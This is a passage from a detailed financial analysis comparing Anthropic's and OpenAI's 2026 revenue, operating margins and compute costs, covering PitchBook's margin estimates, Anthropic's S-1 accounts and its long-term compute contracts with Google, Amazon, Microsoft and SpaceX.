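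The Information's version fits the numbers. Raising $41 billion by 70% gives about $70 billion, so the investor could have applied a full quarter's growth to the "over $40 billion" that OpenAI had reported for mid-August, which would count half the quarter's growth twice.

A gross-up of $20 billion is harder to explain because it is two and a half times the April estimate, and OpenAI had since lost its share of Azure sales. If OpenAI still received 20 cents per dollar from its partners, the partners' customers would have had to spend $25 billion a year on OpenAI's models. Both explanations could be true if the investor was trying to make a comparison and started from the wrong number.

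Reports also disagree about whether the $70 billion figure came from OpenAI. Reuters reported that the company had indicated it to investors at a separate event, while a source told CNN that it had not come from OpenAI. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, stated without qualification that OpenAI had told investors the figure, which is more than the evidence supports.

Even at $70 billion, OpenAI would not have overtaken Anthropic, whose run rate at the end of September was about $71 billion.

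### What each company sells

OpenAI began the year as mainly a consumer business. In April, enterprise customers supplied 40% of its revenue, Parameter reported, and OpenAI expected them to bring in as much as consumers by the end of the year. Businesses supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in early November that the company's enterprise business had doubled in the third quarter and now brought in more than half of revenue, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The common description of OpenAI as a seller of consumer subscriptions is therefore out of date, although consumers still supply a much larger share of its revenue than of Anthropic's.

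Brockman's statement agrees with the earlier figures. If enterprises still supplied 40% of OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter, they paid about $2.7 billion. Double that is $5.4 billion, or 54% of the third quarter's $10 billion. If Anthropic's business customers supplied their usual 80% of its revenue in the third quarter, they paid about $13.6 billion, roughly 2.5 times as much as OpenAI's, which is a wider lead than Anthropic had in total revenue.

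OpenAI also sells advertising, which Anthropic does not. OpenAI pays to serve hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT without a subscription, as CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026) noted. It started showing them advertisements in February and said in August that advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year, Landymore reported, or about 2.5% of OpenAI's total run rate.

### Operating margins

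Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit in both the second and third quarters, while OpenAI lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. Adjusted figures leave out stock-based pay, and Anthropic's also leave out non-cash charitable charges. The table gives the margins with and without these adjustments.

| Quarter and measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Q2, adjusted | 19% | –150% |
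| Q2, including stock-based pay | 8% | –184% |
| Q3, adjusted | 15% | –109% |
| Q3, including stock-based pay | –3% | –135% |

The adjusted OpenAI margins come from documents the Journal saw, as Dina reported. The margins that include stock-based pay use two other Journal figures. CBINEWS gave a second-quarter operating loss of $12.3 billion including stock-based pay, and 金融界 put third-quarter stock-based pay at $2.6 billion, on top of the adjusted loss of $10.9 billion.

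How partner sales are counted cannot explain a difference this large. If partner fees were again 17% of revenue in the third quarter, subtracting those fees from revenue would even raise Anthropic's adjusted margin, from 15% to about 18%.

In August, 金融界's *AI竞赛进入“ROI决胜期* (2026) gave a much lower figure for Anthropic, an adjusted operating profit of about $559 million for the second quarter, or roughly 5% of revenue. That is probably an old forecast, because Anthropic's filed operating profit was $974 million even before the adjustments, which can only raise it.

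OpenAI's margin is improving, though its losses are still growing in dollars. Between the second and third quarters, its revenue rose by $3.3 billion and its adjusted loss by $0.8 billion, so its adjusted costs must have risen by about $4.1 billion, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion. Costs grew 24% while revenue grew 49%. At those rates, OpenAI would take several more quarters to break even.

### Whether the gap is widening

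OpenAI told investors in August that growth had picked up since it released new models in July, but gave no numbers. The third-quarter results supported the claim. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story, attributed the growth to competitive models, "aggressive price cuts" and a greater focus on agents. Gavin Baker, an investor at Atreides Management, told Axios in August that Anthropic had used tokens much more efficiently but that OpenAI had "closed some of the gap".

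Anthropic's lead in quarterly revenue still grew, from $4.9 billion in the second quarter to $7.0 billion in the third. The ratio of its revenue to OpenAI's barely changed, from 1.72 to 1.70, because the two companies grew at almost the same rate.

OpenAI's run rate gained on Anthropic's during the third quarter. At the end of June, Anthropic's run rate was nearly twice OpenAI's, a lead of about $28 billion. By the end of September, it was 1.4 times OpenAI's, a lead of about $21 billion. Quarterly revenue mostly doesn't reflect this change because it includes July, when OpenAI's sales were still far behind.

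OpenAI probably stopped closing the gap in October, when Anthropic's run rate rose by about $10 billion. To add as much, OpenAI would have had to grow 20% that month. OpenAI has forecast a run rate of $70 billion or more by the end of the year, which requires growth of about 12% a month from September's $50 billion. At that pace, its run rate would have reached $56 billion at the end of October, $25 billion behind Anthropic's.

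OpenAI is unlikely to retake the lead this year. Anthropic's run rate would be $94 billion to $105 billion at the end of December if it kept growing at the rates of recent months. OpenAI would reach only $85 billion even if it repeated its 70% growth of the third quarter, far above its own forecast.

### OpenAI's own listing

OpenAI announced in early June, shortly after Anthropic did, that it had submitted confidential paperwork for a stock market listing. It set no date, and 金融界 reported in August that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested 2027. At that time many people still expected the company to list in 2026, according to Wheatley. The Straits Times reported that by November OpenAI had put off its listing until 2027 and was raising private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and that it already had the first $11 billion of that money.

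The delay means that investors cannot yet check OpenAI's revenue against a public filing, or see which partner sales it counts in full.

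## What a dollar of revenue costs: PitchBook's estimate and the filed accounts

Anthropic's largest cost is compute, meaning the chips, data centers and cloud services used to train and run its models. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent about 58 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. Before the company published its accounts, PitchBook had estimated this cost from press reports and said the third quarter would show whether Anthropic's margins were really improving.

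### PitchBook's estimate

On 20 May, CNBC reported that Anthropic had spent 71 cents on compute per dollar of revenue in the first quarter and expected to spend 56 cents in the second. In an estimate published on 9 June, PitchBook subtracted each figure from a dollar and called the remainder Anthropic's gross margin, which gave 29% and 44%.

The 44% was a forecast, since the second quarter was only about half over when CNBC published it. CNBC's source also expected revenue of $10.9 billion for the quarter, so Anthropic was planning to spend about $6.1 billion on compute.

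PitchBook called the 15-cent fall the most important trend in the data but suspected that it might not last. Anthropic rents capacity at Colossus, a computing complex owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. SpaceX charged a reduced price while it brought the capacity online, then the full price of $1.25 billion a month from July. Part of the second-quarter improvement could therefore have come from the temporary discount. PitchBook reasoned that the improvement was lasting if costs per dollar of revenue kept falling in the third quarter at the full price, but "a timing artifact" if they rose again.

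PitchBook did not change its company-wide estimate before the filing. After the $65 billion run rate came out, Harrison Rolfes, who wrote the June note, told Lauricella that he still estimated the gross margin at about 44%. He thought Anthropic needed a margin of about 70%, roughly the same as Microsoft's, to meet its spending commitments.

PitchBook published a much higher figure on 20 July. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, estimated that a leading model costs $6 to $8 to run per million output tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 sold for $25 per million, so at the $7 midpoint Anthropic would keep $18, or 72%. This figure assumes no discounts from list price and subtracts only the cost of answering customers, not training, so it is not a revision of the 44%.

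The July method also works poorly for agents. It assigns the whole cost of running a model to output tokens, but more than 99% of the tokens in the 50-step coding job described earlier were input.

### Running a model and training the next one

A company trains a model by running enormous amounts of text and practice tasks through it and adjusting its internal settings, often on tens of thousands of chips for months. It also pays for experiments and failed attempts. The company spends all this money before the model's first sale, and the amount is the same whether the model later has a thousand customers or a million.

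Running the finished model for customers is called inference, and its total cost rises with every request. A conventional gross margin subtracts only costs of this kind from revenue, while training counts as research and development. PitchBook subtracted all compute costs, including training, so its figure is probably lower than a conventional gross margin.

The difference also affects how a trend looks. Suppose a company earns $100, spends $30 running its models and $25 training new ones, and then doubles its sales while training stays the same:

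| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $200 |
| Running models for customers | $30 | $60 |
| Training | $25 | $25 |
| Margin after running costs | 70% | 70% |
| Margin after all compute | 45% | 58% |

The margin after all compute rises by 13 points only because the company spreads its training costs over more sales. Serving each customer costs as much as before. The company could get a similar result by cutting back on training, but the improvement would last only until competitors released better models.

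However, leaving out training entirely makes an AI company look more profitable than it is. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models, so it has to keep training new ones to keep its customers. The conventional margin is the better guide to whether an extra sale makes money, but the margin after all compute comes closer to measuring whether the business as a whole is profitable.

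### What the S-1 reports

PitchBook expected the S-1 to include a line for cost of revenue, from which readers could calculate the gross margin. Anthropic's income statement does not appear to have one. Nolan reported total operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the third quarter. Subtracting them from revenue of $16.956 billion gives the reported operating loss, so there is no separate cost of revenue. Compute is included in operating expenses, along with items such as marketing and partner fees.

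After the filing, Palazzolo wrote about a far higher margin than PitchBook's in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The 85% cannot be what Anthropic keeps after paying for all its compute, because compute took 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026. If it is the margin on running models for customers, then running them cost 15 cents per dollar of revenue, and most of the compute budget went to training and research.

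Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, urged the SEC to ask the company for more information. The gaps they listed include how much Anthropic pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft individually, and how much it earns through each. This breakdown matters for the margin because the same companies supply compute and resell Claude. A cloud company could, for example, offer cheaper compute in return for a larger share of each Claude sale. Anthropic's compute expense would fall and its marketing expense would rise, so PitchBook's method would show a better margin even if Anthropic had saved nothing.

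### The same calculation with filed figures

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026 from the same period of 2025, according to the amended prospectus. Those figures imply an expense of about $4.4 billion in the 2025 period and $18.8 billion in the 2026 period, the latter equal to about 56% of the $33.2 billion of revenue.

Anthropic's filed compute and infrastructure expense for the first half was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That leaves about $9.8 billion for the third quarter. In *AI*, a newsletter post on the S-1, Parekh (2026) put the second quarter's compute at 48 cents per dollar of revenue, or about $5.5 billion. The other $3.4 billion was from the first quarter.

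| Period in 2026 | Revenue | Compute | Compute per dollar of revenue | Margin by PitchBook's method | PitchBook's estimate in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72 cents | 28% | 29% |
| Q2 | $11.6 billion | $5.5 billion | 48 cents | 52% | 44% |
| Q3 | $17.0 billion | $9.8 billion | 58 cents | 42% | – |
| Nine months | $33.2 billion | $18.8 billion | 56 cents | 44% | – |

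PitchBook's first-quarter estimate was almost exactly right. The match confirms that CNBC's numbers covered all of Anthropic's compute, including training. The second-quarter estimate was 8 points too low because revenue was 6% above the May forecast and compute costs were about 9% below it. The nine-month margin equals PitchBook's 44% only by coincidence, since it averages one quarter with a much lower margin, one with a higher margin and one with a similar margin.

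Anthropic's compute spending per dollar of revenue fell sharply over a longer period. It was $2.51 in the first quarter of 2025, Parekh wrote. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the company's compute costs grew 300% while its revenue grew 1,368%.

Anthropic advertised a compute efficiency gain of more than fourfold among the third-quarter highlights on its website for the offering. The accounts imply that compute cost per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.48 in the third quarter of 2025 to 58 cents a year later, a gain of about 2.6-fold. The company must therefore be using another measure, such as the amount of work its models do with the same compute.

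Figures for 2025 show how much training costs can change the margin. The *Private Company Research Note*, an unofficial compilation of figures on Anthropic, cites leaked documents for a 40% gross margin and $4.1 billion of training spending that year. On revenue of $4.585 billion, a 40% margin means about $2.75 billion of running costs, so running and training together cost almost $6.9 billion. Counting both, as PitchBook's method does, would give a margin of about –49%.

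These leaked numbers are secondhand, but they fit the filed accounts. If Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2025, a full-year total of $6.9 billion leaves $2.5 billion for the fourth quarter. That is between the roughly $2.0 billion for the third quarter and the $3.4 billion for the first quarter of 2026.

The recent margins would be lower under net counting, which subtracts partner fees from revenue. If the fees stayed at about 17% of revenue, as in the first half of 2026, the second-quarter margin would fall from 52% to about 42%, and the third-quarter margin from 42% to about 30%.

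### From an operating profit to an operating loss

Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, but its operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion, turning an operating profit of $974 million into an operating loss of $567 million. In the amended prospectus, quoted by Rijo, Anthropic attributed the loss "primarily" to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations to charity.

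The table divides each quarter's operating costs by its revenue.

| Cents per dollar of revenue | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | 72 | 48 | 58 |
| Donation matching | – | – | 12 |
| All other costs | 63 | 44 | 34 |
| Total operating costs | 135 | 92 | 103 |
| Operating result | –35 | +8 | –3 |

The third-quarter costs appear to add up to 104 because of rounding. "All other costs" includes any donation charges in the first two quarters.

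Without the $2.0 billion donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter, or 8% of revenue, the same margin as in the second quarter. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) attributed the lost profit to the computing bill in its headline. That is only part of the explanation, although Anthropic would have broken even if its short-term compute had cost 11% less.

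The adjusted operating margin, which excludes the donation charges and stock-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%. Nolan attributed the decline largely to the expensive short-term compute. Compute costs rose by 10 cents per dollar of revenue from the second quarter, but the other costs included in this margin fell from about 33 cents to 27 cents, which limited the decline. Adjusted profit rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion.

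The 15% was also better than investors had expected. In October, Anthropic had previewed an adjusted margin of 11% for the quarter, according to a Bloomberg report that Mowshowitz cited.

PitchBook warned in June that stock-based pay, which it guessed at $500 million to $1.5 billion a quarter, could turn an expected adjusted profit of $559 million into a loss. The guess was reasonable, since Anthropic's adjusted profit in the second quarter exceeded its operating profit by about $1.2 billion, presumably mostly because of stock-based pay. The company still made an operating profit because its adjusted profit was almost four times the forecast.

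Stock-based pay takes no cash, but it still costs shareholders, because each new share Anthropic gives an employee reduces the fraction of the company that existing shareholders own. Investors who rely on the adjusted margin treat that pay as free, even though Anthropic would presumably have to offer higher salaries without it.

### What the short-term compute cost

About half of Anthropic's third-quarter compute spending went to capacity under short-term commitments. Anthropic did not say how much more this capacity cost than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. A supplier that rents out chips for a few months risks having them sit idle afterwards, so it has reason to charge more than it would under a long contract, and it can charge even more when chips are scarce.

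A larger premium would explain more of the third quarter's cost increase. The table shows what the same compute would have cost at multi-year prices under three assumptions.

| Assumed short-term premium | Cost of the $5.0 billion at multi-year prices | Total compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $4.0 billion | 52 cents |
| 50% | $3.3 billion | 48 cents |
| 100% | $2.5 billion | 43 cents |

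A premium of 50% would account for the entire rise from 48 to 58 cents. But Anthropic may have used some short-term compute in the second quarter too. If so, the premium would have raised that quarter's costs as well, and would explain less of the increase.

Price cuts also explain about 2 of the 10 cents. They reduced third-quarter revenue by roughly $600 million, and without that reduction the same compute would have cost 56 cents per dollar of revenue.

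The SpaceX contract may be one of the short-term commitments, because either side can end it with 90 days' notice. At the full price it costs $3.75 billion a quarter, or 22 cents per dollar of third-quarter revenue. PitchBook, which worried about the discount ending, and Anthropic, which blamed short-term compute, could therefore be describing largely the same expense.

### The result of PitchBook's test

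Anthropic failed PitchBook's test, if the test is read literally. Its compute cost per dollar of revenue rose in the first quarter in which it paid SpaceX's full price, and PitchBook had said such a rise would mean that the second quarter's improvement was due to timing.

That conclusion is too harsh. Compute spending per dollar of revenue fell by 24 cents between the first and second quarters and then rose by 10, so Anthropic kept more than half of the improvement. The third quarter's 58 cents was also close to the 56 cents that PitchBook had considered a good result for the second. PitchBook thought the company's May valuation would no longer hold if the margin fell below 40%, and the third quarter's margin was 42%.

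PitchBook also argued in the same note that even if the SpaceX discount explained half of the expected improvement, the other half came from fuller use of the hardware and more efficient models, and would last regardless of price. The filed figures fit this mixed outcome better than PitchBook's all-or-nothing test.

Whatever the third-quarter result, the test also could not show whether compute per dollar of revenue had risen because serving customers cost more or because the company was training more. If Anthropic had spent several hundred million dollars more on a new model that quarter, PitchBook's method would have shown a worse margin, even if each customer had become cheaper to serve.

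Anthropic expects to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated infrastructure comes online, Nolan reported. If it does, the margin should recover without a price increase. But if sales grow faster than its contracted capacity, Anthropic could run short of compute and have to pay the higher price again. Long contracts avoid that problem but could leave Anthropic with capacity it cannot use.

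### The $104 billion net loss

Anthropic's net loss was $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 and $23.3 billion in the third quarter, or about $104 billion in nine months. Its operating loss over the same period was about $1.3 billion. Almost all of the difference comes from an accounting rule about convertible notes.

A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that converts into 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises from $100 billion to $300 billion, the note is worth $3 billion. A company that carries the note at its current value must record the extra $2 billion as a loss, because what it owes the investor has become more valuable. The company pays out no cash, and once the note has turned into shares, it has no debt left to revalue.

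Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. According to Parekh, the change in the value of its convertible notes and similar instruments came to $72.4 billion in the first half of the year, about 90% of the net loss. He attributed another $8.8 billion to fair-value accounting on agreements to sell notes.

Parekh also relayed a calculation by The Information that Anthropic lost about $8.4 billion in the first half, excluding the $72.4 billion charge, which is more than the $7.7 billion it lost in all of 2025. That figure still includes the $8.8 billion charge, so it makes the business look worse than it was. Excluding both charges, Anthropic would have made a net profit of roughly $0.4 billion, despite an operating loss of $693 million. The most likely reason is interest on its large cash holdings.

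Existing shareholders bear the cost of the notes, because when a note converts, its holder receives shares and the other shareholders own a smaller part of the company. The $104 billion reflects how much those promised shares gained in value and has little to do with what it costs to run Claude.

### Cash flow

Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion in the first half of 2025. Mowshowitz cited this in calling the company profitable. It was profitable on the adjusted basis, with operating income of $1.6 billion, or 10% of revenue, but it made an operating loss for the half once stock-based pay was counted as a cost.

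Adding back stock-based pay and charitable charges explains about $2.3 billion of the difference between the operating loss and the cash flow. The other $2.3 billion probably came from interest, depreciation (which spreads the cost of past purchases over several years) and the timing of payments. A company that receives money from customers before it pays its suppliers collects extra cash while it is growing, but less of it when growth slows.

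Operating cash flow also leaves out capital spending, which free cash flow subtracts. PitchBook objected in June that Anthropic had "deployed" $126.8 billion of capital without generating positive cumulative free cash flow. "Deployed" was wrong, because Anthropic had raised that money but had not spent most of it. At the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of $141.1 billion raised since its founding. The $9.4 billion difference roughly measures how much more cash the company had used than it had earned, so PitchBook was right that cumulative free cash flow was negative.

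Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including an unused credit line, Nolan reported. That would pay for almost four years of compute without any revenue if quarterly spending stayed at the third quarter's $9.8 billion, but the company has committed to spending far more than that.

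## The long-term compute commitments

When the $65 billion run rate became public in August, the compute contracts Anthropic had announced were worth about $145 billion, according to the investment site inter.capital. The site counted three agreements, and evidently reached its total by adding a ten-year Amazon deal of more than $100 billion to a SpaceX contract of up to $45 billion. The third, with Google and the chip company Broadcom, had no published price. The $30 billion of Microsoft cloud services listed in *Anthropic IPO Preview* brings the total to $175 billion. In its amended prospectus of 10 November, Anthropic put its commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and supporting infrastructure.

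Much of the difference already existed in August but was not public. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reported that by 30 June Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. The company had also agreed to fixed or minimum purchases of $265.6 billion, though the two amounts may overlap. Six months earlier, each amount was between $50 billion and $55 billion.

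### What the total includes

Anthropic left the total blank in the S-1 of 26 October, so journalists added up the contracts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a range of $542 billion to $567 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gave $630 billion for seven contracts, and Herrera and Kahn calculated as much as $750 billion. Anthropic published a total of $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later.

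EconoTimes reported when Anthropic expects the payments to fall due:

| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | $30 billion |

The first two rows add up to $451.6 billion. Most of the contracts for the years after 2030 do not exist yet, so the low average for that period doesn't mean that Anthropic expects to need less compute then.

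Almost a quarter of the $895.4 billion in commitments may never fall due. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), about $213.8 billion is in arrangements with exercisable termination rights or that start only if certain conditions are met.

On the other hand, the total leaves out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion for compute that Anthropic has arranged to buy without a fixed dollar commitment. Most of it is for TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, which Google and other suppliers are to deliver between 2028 and 2031. According to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), their cost depends on how much capacity arrives, how Anthropic deploys it, the pricing and whether certain conditions are met. If all of this goes ahead, Anthropic's commitments will total $1.05 trillion to $1.08 trillion.

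### Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX

Every priced deal that Anthropic had announced with these four suppliers turned out to be larger in the filings.

| Supplier and chips | Announced by August | In the filings | Term | Early exit for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (TPUs) | no price | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceX (Nvidia) | up to $45 billion | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
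| Amazon (Trainium) | over $100 billion | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft (GPUs) | $30 billion | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | after a serious breach, or for undelivered capacity |

The Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts set minimums that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Google's and Amazon's include a true-up, a payment for any shortfall. If Anthropic had bought only $100 billion of Google's services by the end of the term, it would owe Google the missing $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, spread the minimums evenly over each contract and got $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft.

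The suppliers must deliver computing capacity before they can collect payment for it. Microsoft's contract is the clearest example, since Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

SpaceX's figure is a ceiling, so Herrera and Kahn's total of "at least $389.9 billion", which adds it to the other three, overstates what Anthropic must pay. SpaceX's prospectus listed the original contract at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Further deals, the last in October, will raise the bill to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expects in December.

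Anthropic and SpaceX can each end their two agreements with 90 days' notice, but they can't give notice until the initial periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as early as possible, both agreements would be over by the end of May. Eight months of payments from October, at $3.1 billion a month, would total about $25 billion, though the actual amount would be lower because the capacity is still arriving.

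Anthropic probably counts only this unavoidable part in its total. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the $69.8 billion then due within a year includes about $45.8 billion of longer-term commitments and $4.3 billion of conditional ones. The remaining $19.7 billion is presumably for SpaceX, but a full year of SpaceX at $3.1 billion a month would cost $37 billion. If this reading is right, Anthropic's compute bill for the year will be well above $70.7 billion unless it drops SpaceX in the spring.

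The 90-day clause also lets SpaceX, which develops competing AI models, cut Anthropic off. PitchBook estimated in June that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. The contract has since more than doubled, so the move would presumably cost more now. But SpaceX has a strong reason not to cut Anthropic off, because 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue came from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

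### Smaller suppliers and conditional contracts

The Herrera and Kahn totals imply about $85 billion for Nscale and Lambda, two companies that rent out Nvidia chips. In August, Anthropic was reportedly negotiating a six-year Nscale contract worth about $45 billion for a site in West Virginia, according to Vested Finance's *Anthropic’s $35 Billion Cloud Deal Shows Just How Expensive the AI Race*. The site should start operating in late 2027.

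Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to raise the money, and $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, calculated that one year of Nscale's Anthropic contract is worth about 23 times Nscale's revenue. The same newsletter found an $11.6 billion, seven-year Anthropic contract that the internet company Akamai reported to the SEC but Anthropic's prospectus does not name.

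AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, agreed to supply up to two gigawatts of its MI450 chips from 2027 and to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic as milestones are met, according to Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions to make sure AI demand never runs out*. Data-center capacity is usually measured in electrical power, and two gigawatts is about the output of two large nuclear reactors. This deal also depends on pricing, financing and capacity terms.

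If such a supplier fails, Anthropic doesn't owe the money but also doesn't get the chips, so it would have to go back to short-term compute, which cost it $5.0 billion in the third quarter. In the 2 November amendment, Anthropic added a warning about its suppliers' access to financing. A week earlier, Elon Musk had written that debt markets were almost closed to companies that depend on AI data centers for their revenue. Musk has an interest in this claim because he runs SpaceX, which competes with those companies for Anthropic's business.

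Only about $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments falls in the first twelve months. Anthropic will therefore be able to give notice on the SpaceX capacity well before most of this replacement capacity is due.

### Anthropic Direct

Under a conventional cloud contract, one company supplies the building, electricity, chips and staff and charges a single price for all of it. Anthropic arranges these separately under the name Anthropic Direct. It leases the chips itself and places them in dedicated data centers that partners build and run for it.

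The first such data center opened this year. In November 2025, Anthropic had announced a plan to invest $50 billion in sites in Texas and New York with the developer Fluidstack, which now provides some of these services. In August 2026, it added a venture called Theseus Infrastructure with Macquarie Asset Management and the Singaporean investor GIC. GIC and funds managed by Macquarie will own the venture, and Anthropic will rent the buildings on long leases, according to Macquarie (2026).

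Splitting the purchase lets Anthropic commit first to the building and its power connection, which take longest to arrange. It can then wait to choose the chips, which cost far more, until it knows better how many it needs and which kind is best. Tully put chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data center's cost.

Leasing the building and the chips separately may also be cheaper than renting from a cloud company. The investment research firm 22V Research (2026) estimated that recent deals with Nscale and Lambda cost about $16 million a year per megawatt, while a building with power but no chips costs about $2 million. For one gigawatt, that is $16 billion a year against $2 billion. Anthropic saves money if it can lease and run the chips for less than the $14 billion difference, part of which is the cloud company's profit.

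Outside investors pay for most of the hardware. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) puts its equipment leases from Broadcom at $161.2 billion. Smalera described one reported deal of this type, in which investors lend about $36 billion to a company set up to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. The rent repays the lenders. Broadcom supports the safer part of the debt by backing the chips' future value.

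Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to pay chip rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest rate is 9% and that Anthropic can add the interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the whole amount at once and paid nothing for five years, it would owe nearly $65 billion. The loan would help in a year when cash was short, but it would make the compute considerably more expensive.

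The longest obligations under Anthropic Direct are for electricity and buildings. Some run for 20 years with annual price increases, and require Anthropic to pay for unused capacity and to cover fuel costs without a cap. The Broadcom chip leases run for five years, so a 20-year power contract would span four of them. Anthropic would have to keep paying for the power even if it could no longer afford to replace the chips.

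### Why Anthropic commits years ahead

Anthropic generally buys compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, so it would have had to order its October 2026 capacity between April and October 2025. Its run rate grew about twelvefold in the year to October 2026. Ordering enough compute for that growth would have been imprudent, and Anthropic acknowledged in the S-1 that it has underestimated its needs in the past.

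Anthropic made up its compute shortfall with short-term compute at higher prices. Long contracts are cheaper partly because a developer can borrow against a ten-year agreement with Anthropic. Scarcity is another reason for Anthropic to sign long contracts. Google, Amazon and Microsoft need chips for their own AI products, and Anthropic warned that they could put those products first.

Fixed contracts also benefit Anthropic when sales beat expectations. Zinner noted that Anthropic attributed the fall in its compute costs per dollar of revenue to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance. If sales fall short, the committed costs are spread over less revenue, and the cost per dollar is higher.

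Dario Amodei said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that Anthropic would lose customers to competitors if it bought too little compute, and might not earn enough to pay its bills if it bought too much, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). He said the company plans around growth near the 10th percentile, an outcome it expects to beat nine times out of ten.

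### What revenue would cover the payments

Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion in compute costs over the four and a quarter years from October 2026 to the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. Compute costs were about 57% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. To keep them at that share, Anthropic would need average revenue of $106 billion divided by 0.57, or about $186 billion a year. The table repeats the calculation for other shares. Its last column gives the steady growth from October's run rate of $81 billion that would produce the required revenue.

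| Compute as a share of revenue | Average revenue needed | Compared with $81 billion | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $266 billion | 3.3 times | 64% |
| 50% | $213 billion | 2.6 times | 51% |
| 57% | $186 billion | 2.3 times | 43% |
| 70% | $152 billion | 1.9 times | 32% |
| 100% | $106 billion | 1.3 times | 14% |

Growth of 43% a year is about 3% a month, well below the 8% a month that Anthropic averaged from August to October. But that growth would have to last more than four years and take the run rate to about $365 billion by the end of 2030. In the last row, compute would use up all of Anthropic's revenue and leave nothing for staff, marketing or partner fees.

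The first year requires faster growth than the average. If compute takes 57% of revenue, Anthropic needs about $124 billion of revenue over the twelve months to September 2027 to cover the $70.7 billion due by then. It would reach that by growing about 7.5% a month from October's sales of about $6.75 billion, which means staying close to its recent pace for almost another year. If it grows more slowly, compute will take a larger share of revenue.

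These sums treat the commitments as Anthropic's whole compute bill, but Anthropic will almost certainly buy more than the minimums, and the TPU estimate and most of the SpaceX contract appear to be additional. The bill could also be smaller, since some conditional contracts may never start. If all $213.8 billion of the conditional and terminable commitments were due before 2031 and none went ahead, the remaining payments would average $56 billion a year, and revenue of about $98 billion would cover them at a 57% share. Payments also differ from the compute expense in the accounts, particularly for leases, so the 57% is only approximate.

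### If demand falls short

At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue from customers that it had not yet booked, less than a fifth of the compute payments due in the following year. The company wrote in its S-1 that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments.

Nolan reported that Anthropic had $146.6 billion of liquidity on 30 September, before any money from the listing. By Sean's count, this was made up of $95.6 billion in cash, $36.3 billion in short-term investments and $14.8 billion in unused credit. The total would cover the first year's payments about twice.

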